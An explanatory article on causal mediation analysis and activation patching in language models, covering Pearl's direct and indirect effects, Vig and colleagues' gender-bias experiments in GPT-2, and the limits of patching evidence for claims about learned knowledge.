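# What causal mediation analysis reveals about the knowledge language models learn in training

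## How causal mediation analysis works on a language model

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and how much bypasses it. The method was developed to answer questions about people, such as whether an employer prefers men as such or prefers qualifications that more of the male applicants have. Researchers now also use it on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this case, the cause is a change in the text the model receives, the effect is a change in the text it predicts, and the mediator is some part of the network in between. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the popularity of this approach to a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by Vig, Gehrmann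 and colleagues (2020).

A language model stores what it learns from text in its weights, millions or billions of numbers that no one can read as statements. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024) compare studies of gender stereotypes, grammar and arithmetic and find the same underlying question in all of them: which knowledge did the network acquire in training? They also ask which domains of that knowledge are active while the model processes a given prompt.

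Knowledge here means a fact or regularity that the model learned in training and that affects its output. Examples include the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, and the association of nurses with women, which is a pattern in the training text and not information about any particular nurse. A name that the model copies from its prompt does not count, because it did not come from training. Information that the network never uses does not count either, even if researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it. For example, a probe may identify a word's grammatical gender from the network's internal values even though the network never uses that information. Vig and colleagues turned to mediation analysis partly because of this limitation of probes.

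### The parts of a Transformer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are common words or fragments of words. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Each token enters a Transformer as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model looks up in a learned table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2, the OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of the early research rests, has 12 layers in its small version and 48 in its largest. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer a hidden state. Layers never replace the hidden state outright; they add to it, and the running sum goes by the name of residual stream.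 *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, which in words is:

hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads produce the first of these additions. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that token and each earlier one, then adds a transformed, weighted sum of their vectors to the current hidden state. Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

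The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's vector separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this layer as a kind of lookup memory. Each inner unit responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. This interpretation makes MLP layers a natural place to look for stored facts.

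After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", the model therefore predicts the next token from the hidden state at "that", a word with no gender associations of its own. What the model has learned about nurses can affect the prediction only if attention heads carry it forward from "nurse".

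### Drug, headache and aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, set out the definitions that this research uses. One of his examples is a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease or perhaps strengthens or weakens the drug. The manufacturer is considering a version that doesn't cause headaches and wants to know whether it would still work.

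Let Y(a, b) stand for a patient's outcome under treatment a, with the amount of aspirin that this patient would take under treatment b. With 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug, the three effects are:

- **Total effect** = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). The patient gets the drug and takes aspirin as usual. An ordinary trial measures this.
- **Direct effect** = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). The patient gets the drug, but only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it.
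- **Indirect effect** = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). The patient gets no drug, but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led to.

The manufacturer's question is about the direct effect. Pearl calls the last two effects "natural" because each patient's dose of aspirin is the one that patient would have chosen, not a standard amount prescribed by an experimenter.

In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Elsewhere they need not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. For this patient the direct effect is zero, since the drug without aspirin does nothing. Suppose that aspirin without the drug does nothing either. Then the indirect effect is also zero, and yet the treated patient recovers. The recovery belongs to the combination, and the arithmetic needs a term for it:

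interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The total effect is the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the interaction between them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to Transformers. It points out that the residual stream, a running sum, carries information past every component, and that later layers combine this information with the component's output in nonlinear ways. The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly alike and can be large when they are not.

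### The nurse and the man

Vig and colleagues apply the same analysis to a language model, with a change of wording as the drug and a part of the network as the aspirin. In their example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model favors neither pronoun. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

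Because raw probabilities vary so much from one prompt to the next, Vig and colleagues express each effect as a proportional change:

total effect = (31.5 / 2.4) ÷ (3.1 / 22.4) − 1 ≈ 93.8

The paper reports 92.6, calculated from the rounded ratios 13.1 and 0.14. By either figure, changing one word multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by more than 90.

That number reflects two things the model has learned, only one of which is a stereotype. The model has learned that text about nurses tends to continue with "she", which is the stereotype, and that a man is "he", which is vocabulary. If the model had no gender preference for nurses (a ratio of exactly 1) but treated "man" the same way, this swap would still show a total effect of 12.1. The factor of 95 is the product of about 13 for the word "man" and about 7 for the stereotype about nurses.

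The total effect leaves the inside of the model closed. To open it, the experimenter chooses a mediator, for example one neuron. Vig and colleagues use "neuron" for a single number in the hidden state at the profession word, whereas Ferrando and colleagues keep the term for the inner units of an MLP layer. With the first meaning, the measurement takes four runs of the same model:

1. Run "The nurse said that". Save the neuron's value at "nurse" and note the ratio, 0.14.
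2. Run "The man said that". Save the same neuron's value at "man" and note the ratio, 13.1.
3. Run the nurse prompt again, but overwrite the neuron with the value from step 2 and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The new ratio, divided by 0.14, minus 1, is the neuron's **indirect effect**.
4. Run the man prompt again, but overwrite the neuron with the value from step 1. The new ratio, divided by 0.14, minus 1, is the **direct effect**, the part of the change that does not depend on this neuron moving.

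If the ratio in step 3 stays at 0.14, the neuron's indirect effect is zero, meaning that on its own it transmits none of the effect of changing "nurse" to "man". If the ratio jumped to 13.1, changing that one number would reproduce the whole effect of changing the word. The ratio can also fall below 0.14, which makes the indirect effect negative because the value from the man run pushes the model further towards "she". Across their prompts about professions, Vig and colleagues found that most neurons contribute little and that many diminish the overall effect. Overwriting all the numbers at the profession word, from the first vector onwards, provides a check on the method, since it is equivalent to changing the word itself and must therefore produce the full total effect.

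Pearl, following the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, notes that measuring a natural direct effect in a clinical trial would require testing the same people twice, with and without treatment. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug, researchers would have to give that patient the drug, and the patient would then no longer be untreated. Statisticians therefore have to rely on assumptions and on averages over groups. A language model, however, has fixed weights and carries nothing over from one run to the next, so an experimenter can observe both outcomes for the same sentence and save any internal value.

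Experimenters can also run the analysis on an untrained copy of the model. Across Vig and colleagues' prompts about professions, the average total effect was 112.28 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights. This comparison addresses the first of Rocchetti and Ferrara's questions because it shows that the sensitivity to gender came from training, not the architecture.

### Activation patching

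Steps 3 and 4 are instances of activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another. Other names for it include interchange intervention and causal tracing, though many researchers reserve "causal tracing" for a variant that corrupts part of the prompt with random noise. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP layer. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the same layer's output with the saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where the network handles the landmark.

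The map depends on the pair of prompts. Both of these prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them changes neither property and cannot show which components handle them. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest other partners for the Colosseum prompt. An Italian translation would help identify the components that track the language. A pair ending in "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would help identify those that select which attribute of the Colosseum to produce.

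A well-chosen pair of prompts can reveal a mediator even when the total effect on the answer is zero. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses prompts that list two pairs of items and then repeat the first item of one pair, so that the right continuation is its partner. The second prompt lists the same pairs in the opposite order, so the right answer is the same but sits in a different slot. If a head carries the slot number, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should make the model give the wrong answer, the item now in the old slot. Two heads in the model's first layer produced most of this error.

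The result also depends on the direction of the swap. In step 3 the experimenter puts a value from the man run into the nurse run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to shift the answer. Putting the nurse value into the man run instead, and measuring how much of the preference for "he" disappears, tests whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not equivalent. In the notation of the drug example, the first measures Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), Pearl's indirect effect, while the second measures Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which equals the indirect effect plus the interaction. Both quantities are called the "natural indirect effect", so two papers can correctly report different figures for the same head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, use the name for the second quantity and call Pearl's version the "pure" indirect effect.

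Experimenters also choose what to patch and what to measure. The mediator can be one neuron, one attention head, the output of an MLP layer, a full hidden state, or a direction in the hidden state that doesn't align with any single neuron. Many later studies measure the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", instead of the ratio of probabilities. These choices affect the result, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the advice to treat each finding as evidence about one particular set-up.

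*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) applied the procedure head by head to Gemma 4, a recent open model from Google that handles images as well as text. The option that matched an example by its relation was in position A in one prompt and position B in the other. A few heads accounted for nearly all of the effect on the model's choice, and most had almost no effect. When the researchers set the outputs of the three heads with the largest effects to zero, the model's direct answers fell to chance, but it was right every time when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The parts that matter for one task in one model can therefore change with how the model reaches its answer, and an answer to Rocchetti and Ferrara's second question holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it.

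## What an effect inside the network can and cannot prove about knowledge

In patching, the same prompts and the same swap produce the same number every time. The uncertainty arises when an experimenter sees that copying a value moves the prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris" and infers that the model keeps the location of the Colosseum there. Whether the effect supports that inference depends on the two prompts, how the experimenter damaged or restored the run, and what the rest of the network computed during it.

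### Answers, probes and interventions

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to test its answers. A model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" under many different wordings can evidently produce that fact. But the right answer could also come from a more general pattern, such as predicting "Rome" after the name of any ancient monument. A wrong answer may mean only that the prompt failed to bring out something the model had learned. Vig and colleagues add that such tests give no insight into how the parts of the network contribute to the answer.

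When a probe accurately predicts a property on new prompts, such as a landmark's country, the hidden states must contain that information, whether or not the model uses it. The model may still not have learned the property itself, because a probe with enough training examples can compute it from other information in the hidden states. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. Mueller and colleagues note that probing studies lacked consistent baselines for judging a probe's accuracy.

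In an intervention, researchers change a value inside the network and observe the output, so they can show that the model uses information as well as contains it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the limits of this evidence using a model's refusal of harmful requests. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a certain layer. A successful intervention supports the stronger claim that changing this layer changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new kind of attack. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often report the weaker kind of evidence as if it were the stronger kind.

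By the same reasoning, patching the Colosseum prompt shows that some value in the network influences the choice between two cities on that prompt. This effect supports a claim about learned knowledge only if the difference between the prompts isolates that knowledge and the effect comes from training.

### The prompt pair and the untrained copy

As with the Colosseum prompts, comparing two prompts can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between them, so a zero effect does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any part that detects political leaders in general, even if the model knows well what a political leader is.

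Much of the evidence on this point comes from a task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a small set of connected parts that reproduces most of the model's behaviour. Its "name mover" heads copy a name from earlier in the prompt to the output, and its "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried to rediscover this circuit by patching one head at a time. When they altered the second "John", which changes the name the sentence repeats, they missed most of the three name movers. When they instead altered the first "John" and the "Mary", which changes the names available to copy, almost every version of the procedure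 found all three.

Even a well-chosen pair cannot show that an effect reflects learning, since a network with random weights also gives different outputs for different prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically written explanations of a network's features scored highly on random structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes random networks as the null hypothesis. (The title alludes to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs until the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests.) The researcher applies the same method to many copies of the network with randomized weights, scores the resulting explanations, and calculates:

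p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 99 random copies matches the real network, p is 0.01. Copies with fully random weights have the same architecture but none of the learning, which is why comparing GPT-2 small with its untrained copy could link its gender sensitivity to training.

Comparing a trained network with a random one cannot show which piece of knowledge produces an effect, because the two differ in everything the trained network has learned, from spelling to geography. Only the prompt pair can narrow the effect down to a particular piece of knowledge.

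### A toy network

Heimersheim and Nanda show how far the tests for sufficiency (restoring a part in a damaged run) and necessity (damaging it in a clean run) can disagree. Their example is a network of three parts. A and B feed into C, which alone determines the answer. In the clean run, A and B are both 1 and C outputs 1, the right answer. In the damaged run, all three are 0. The table gives C's output for two versions of the network, one in which C outputs 1 if either input is 1 and one in which it outputs 1 only if both are.

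| Run | A | B | Output if either suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A damaged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Damaged, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Damaged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a network where either A or B is enough to produce the right answer, restoring A in the damaged run brings the answer back, but damaging A in the clean run changes nothing because B still produces it. In a network that needs both, damaging A in the clean run destroys the answer, but restoring A in the damaged run doesn't bring it back because B is still at 0. An experimenter who only restores parts would therefore call A decisive in the first network and irrelevant in the second, while one who only damages parts would conclude the opposite.

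In the both-needed network, restoring A leaves the output unchanged, although A carries half of what the answer requires. This is a counterexample to a common rule of interpretation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, states the rule that if patching a value into the other run leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

The toy network can also be used to calculate the interaction between direct and indirect effects. Switching from the damaged prompt to the clean one has a total effect of 1. With A as the mediator, the indirect effect comes from restoring A alone, and the direct effect comes from switching prompts while holding A at 0, so that only B acts. When either part suffices, both effects are 1, and the interaction, which is the total effect minus their sum, is −1. When both parts are needed, as with Pearl's patient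 who recovers only on the drug and aspirin together, both effects are 0 and the interaction of +1 accounts for the entire total effect.

Effects in real networks are sometimes additive and sometimes not. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in their gender experiments came close to adding up, which they call surprising in a nonlinear model. Zhang and Nanda found clear departures from additivity when they restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring layers together gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers singly. The layers may jointly perform a computation that no single layer can, as in the both-needed network. Restoring them together may also stop damaged information from re-entering between layers.

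### Backup parts and missed interactions

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem of two causes that would each suffice alone to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle would still break without one of the rocks, so a test that removes one rock at a time would detect neither cause.

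Language models contain a version of this in which one part serves as a backup for another. If an experimenter disables a name mover head in GPT-2 small, a backup head that normally contributes little starts to copy the name. The measured damage then understates the main head's contribution, and experimenters can't detect the backup head's role until they disable the main head. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the compensation is incomplete. They cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, and the remaining 30% is usually large enough to detect. Mueller also grants that parts with similar roles generally add to each other's effect, so each remains detectable, and that as of 2024 no one had demonstrated a group of fully redundant parts in a large language model.

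The method is simple but can miss a few parts. Mueller warns that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the method would systematically miss the more redundant kinds. Researchers can address this by patching in both directions, disabling the parts already found and searching again, and testing sets of parts together when there are few enough combinations.

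A part can also affect an intermediate step without affecting the answer. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, which saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. In Pythia 70M, a small open model, earlier researchers had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit showed nothing leading up to it. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of on the answer and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

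How much can single patches miss in principle? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work this out for a head A that feeds a head B, with their outputs summarized by the numbers a and b. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes, and in the simplest case its output follows a straight line, b = ma + c. When the experimenter patches B, A keeps its original value a₀. All the measurements therefore lie on two lines, and on both of them this expression is zero:

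(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Adding a term that is zero under every single patch to an explanation leaves its predictions about single patches unchanged, but changes its predictions for cases in which both heads change independently. A cubic polynomial in a and b has ten coefficients, and single patches leave three combinations of them undetermined. With five parts, the cubic has 56 coefficients, and single patches leave 40 combinations undetermined.

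The solution is to patch both heads. The experimenter measures B's effect with A unchanged, measures it again with A replaced, and subtracts. Kadu and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition and name mover heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, replacing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the results stayed within limits they had set in advance for all eight sentence templates. They regard the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Still, it suggests that the theoretical blind spot matters little in this much-studied circuit, though other circuits need to be tested separately.

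### Noise and the choice of measure

Causal tracing adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, such as "The Colosseum". The resulting vectors are unlike any the model processed in training, so parts of the model may behave in ways they never would on real text.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Under noise, the effect of restoring neighbouring MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as under word swaps. They then looked for abnormal behaviour in the task with John and Mary. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word swap, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise the weight was split between them, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads repaired the word-swap run completely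 but the noisy run only about half. The noise had evidently disrupted the name movers themselves as well as removing information from the prompt.

Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps wherever there is a suitable word to swap in, but they do not dismiss results obtained with noise as illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, they found sharper peaks with word swaps than with noise. A peak that appears under both kinds of damage is stronger evidence than a peak under noise alone.

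The conclusion can also depend on how the output is measured. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4. This can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 27% to 73%, so the same contribution can look negligible or decisive. When Zhang and Nanda swapped words in factual prompts, effects at the subject's last token totalled 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. A researcher using probability would have much more reason to say that the model handles the fact at the subject's last token.

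Measuring probability can also hide parts of the model that work against the right answer. After a word swap in the names task, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two known harmful heads therefore went undetected, although the logit difference revealed it. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely disrupts the model can make it less confident of the wrong answer, which raises the difference and looks like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still generally prefer the logit difference, but advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures.

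Vig and colleagues measure effects on the ratio of "he" to "she", which is the exponential of a logit difference. Two parts of the network that each add 1 to the logit difference therefore have effects of about 1.7 each on the ratio but 6.4 together, so they appear to interact even though their contributions to the logits add. Rocchetti and Ferrara warn that the measures used in different studies share no absolute scale. Researchers can rank the effects within one experiment, but cannot conclude from two experiments that one model is more biased than another.

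### Carrying information and storing it

A name mover head has a large effect on the answer "Mary", but it does not store the name, which comes from the prompt. The head has learned at most how to copy. The distinction is harder to draw with facts, because the answer does come from the weights and we have to determine which ones.

Heimersheim and Nanda construct an example with the phrase "Nobel Peace", which a model should continue with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output in a damaged run is enough to restore the answer, because that output already reflects the clean values of everything before it. Restoring only the head's output does not help, since "Peace" is still missing. Only damaging the parts one by one shows that the head is involved.

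Restoring the last layer's hidden state at the last token always restores the answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. This would be true even if the last layer had contributed nothing. When restoring a hidden state brings back the answer, it shows that the information was present by that layer, but not where it came from.

A narrower intervention patches the output of an MLP layer instead of the full hidden state, which isolates what that layer adds. Path patching lets a change in one part of the network reach only one chosen later part, which shows whether the two are connected directly. Neither technique fully establishes whether an MLP layer stores the knowledge, because the layer may transform information that earlier layers supplied. Some researchers have edited the weights themselves, and they dispute whether the places with the largest effects are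 the best places to edit.

### Rival explanations of the same measurements

Even if an explanation passes every test, another might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and used interventions to test whether the neurons behaved like each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

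The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models because they also learn many things at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

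They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Whether uniqueness matters for knowledge depends largely on the claim. In all the rival explanations the network computes XOR, but the intermediate steps and their location differ. "The model has learned that the Colosseum is in Rome" is therefore a safer conclusion than "the model looks up the city in layer 16". Further kinds of intervention can rule out some of the rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to distinguish two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetized.

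Even a unique explanation would be of little use if it changed with every sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact indirect effects for the connections between parts of GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. Most researchers use faster approximations, and with a common one the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The team then repeatedly redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset and ran an automated search for circuits each time. The average overlap between two such circuits, across three models and three tasks, was 0.561, measured as the number of connections they shared divided by the total number of distinct connections in the pair. The researchers suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling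 a circuit stable. They add that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally valid, because some of it may be noise that better methods could remove.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) removed part of this variation. Their method of scoring connections gave circuits that were at least as stable under resampling as the leading method's, and often more stable. Differences between sentence templates remained. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with those from the other. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard had reported a fairly high overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, but they compared circuits averaged over many prompts, which can be stable without describing any single prompt well. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual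 prompts.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits resulting from different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable, which is evidence that they are not just versions of the same computation. A claim that a particular circuit holds a piece of knowledge therefore needs to survive new prompts, new wordings and reasonable changes to the analysis.

### Unasked questions and training documents

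Better experiments can reduce all of these problems, but some limits come from the design itself. For every experiment, the researcher has to choose a prompt pair and a measure of the output that test for a particular piece of knowledge. Vig and colleagues could measure a stereotype about nurses because they already suspected one. If they had tested only professions, their results would not have shown whether the model had learned stereotypes about nationality or age. Mediation analysis can confirm that a model has learned something and help to locate the parts involved, but it cannot produce a list of everything the model knows.

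Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that causal mediation analysis could map the human values in a model's training documents and so give an objective picture of the values of a society or a historical period. But a researcher would first have to choose which values to look for and write a pair of prompts for each, so the picture would reflect those choices as well as the documents.

The proposal also runs into the other limit, which is that mediation analysis cannot identify which training documents the knowledge came from, because it varies the prompt and the internal values but holds the weights fixed. Comparison with an untrained copy shows only that training as a whole was responsible. Tracing the association between nurses and "she" to news reports, novels or web forums would require changing the training data and retraining the model, or estimating the result of doing so. Mueller and colleagues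 list influence functions as a separate method for tracing a model's behaviour to specific training examples.

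## Word-swap experiments on gender stereotypes and grammar

Many of these difficulties are smaller when the two prompts are ordinary sentences that differ in one word, because the experimenter doesn't have to add noise and knows exactly what changed. Vig and colleagues used such pairs to study gender stereotypes. Later researchers applied the method to grammar, where only one of the two continuations is correct.

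### Professions and pronouns

Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They first put "woman" and "man" in the profession's place to check that gender affected the predictions for every template. The odds favoured "she" by between 2.5 and 45 to 1 after "woman", and "he" by between 3 and 55 to 1 after "man". They then replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman".

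Two other sets of prompts, Winobias and Winogender, test for gender stereotypes with an ambiguous pronoun. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" makes sense if "she" is the farmer. The experimenters change "she" to "he" and measure how far the odds move from "was caring" to "was screaming". Neither continuation mentions gender, so this swap depends much less on vocabulary than the swap from "nurse" to "man".

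The average total effects were:

| Model | Parameters | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 million | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

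On the Winograd-style sets, the effect mostly grows with model size and then levels off. On the professions set, it follows no steady trend, although the largest model has by far the largest effect. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases.

For professions, the effect is far larger in the trained model than in its untrained copy. The gap is much smaller for the pronoun puzzles, where GPT-2 small has only two to four times the untrained effect. These averages leave out prompts with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This selection raises any average, which probably explains why even random weights give a positive figure. Without it, the Winobias effect falls from 0.25 to 0.115 in GPT-2 small and from 1.05 to 0.66 in GPT-2 XL. The larger models still show a clear effect, but the smallest model tested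 shows almost none (0.012).

The models' bias moderately matches the stereotypes people hold. Each profession had crowdsourced ratings of how male or female it is, by definition and by stereotype. These ratings correlated with the logarithm of the total effect at between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on the model, which means they account for roughly 12% to 20% of the variation between professions. For the pronoun puzzles, the correlation with gender statistics for the occupations was weaker, at 0.17 to 0.26.

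Vig and colleagues also report a much larger effect in GPT-2 small for stereotypically female professions (129.36) than for male ones (15.16), and suggest that people stereotype women's professions more strongly. But the labels on these two figures may be reversed. The paper lists about 120 male professions and 26 female ones, and the overall average of 112.28 is close to the larger figure, which is possible only if that figure belongs to the larger group. The same is true of the other four trained models.

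Another experiment replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were far smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four models from DistilGPT-2 to GPT-2 large, and no layer stood out. Vig and colleagues conclude that these models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test is weak, though, because "they" after "The accountant said that" can also refer to a group of other people.

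### Heads and neurons behind the gender effect

For the pronoun puzzles, Vig and colleagues used attention heads as the mediators. They copied each head's attention weights at the pronoun from the "he" run into the "she" run. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. The team then built a set of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six added were in layers 4 and 5. In an untrained copy of the model, the effects weren't concentrated in a few heads.

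Ten heads can match the effect of all 144 partly because many of the other 134 reduce it. Of the three strongest heads, one attends to the person the stereotype favours, another to the words just after that person is mentioned, and the third to the other person. The model uses these heads to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and the stereotype affects its answer through them.

The sum of the heads' individual effects was close to the effect of patching them all together, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. Vig and colleagues infer that the heads work largely independently. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on the same Winobias data and found that the combined effect of some pairs was clearly larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Both findings can be true because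 positive and negative interactions between pairs can cancel out in the total.

For the professions prompts, the mediators were the individual numbers, or neurons, in the hidden state at the profession word. The strongest were in the word embedding (the vector the model looks up for the token) and the first layer after it. In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that group came from these two layers. This early peak is expected because patching the whole embedding amounts to changing the word. A smaller rise in the middle layers is more informative, since it appeared in every trained GPT-2 model but not in the untrained one.

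The neurons' separate effects in GPT-2 small sum to 4.0, while their joint effect is 112.3. Vig and colleagues describe this as synergy, but much of the gap may arise because they measure effects as ratios, which multiply when combined. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would then give a joint effect of about e⁴ − 1, or 54, without any special interaction between neurons.

The results for heads also held in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models from 2019. In BERT, which fills in blanks instead of continuing text, the effect was concentrated in a few heads only under some ways of scoring the continuations. None of the five models outside the GPT-2 family showed the same sharp drop in neuron effects after the embedding. The gender effect therefore appears in every Transformer the team tested, but its path through the layers varies.

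### Social bias in newer models

Later studies cover newer models and more kinds of bias, often using noise or injected values instead of a word swap. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied gender, race and profession in four open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Pythia. They compared each model's likelihoods for two sentences that differ in one description, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". They then added noise to the word for the group ("Italy"), restored one hidden state at a time, and measured how much of the lost difference in likelihood came back.

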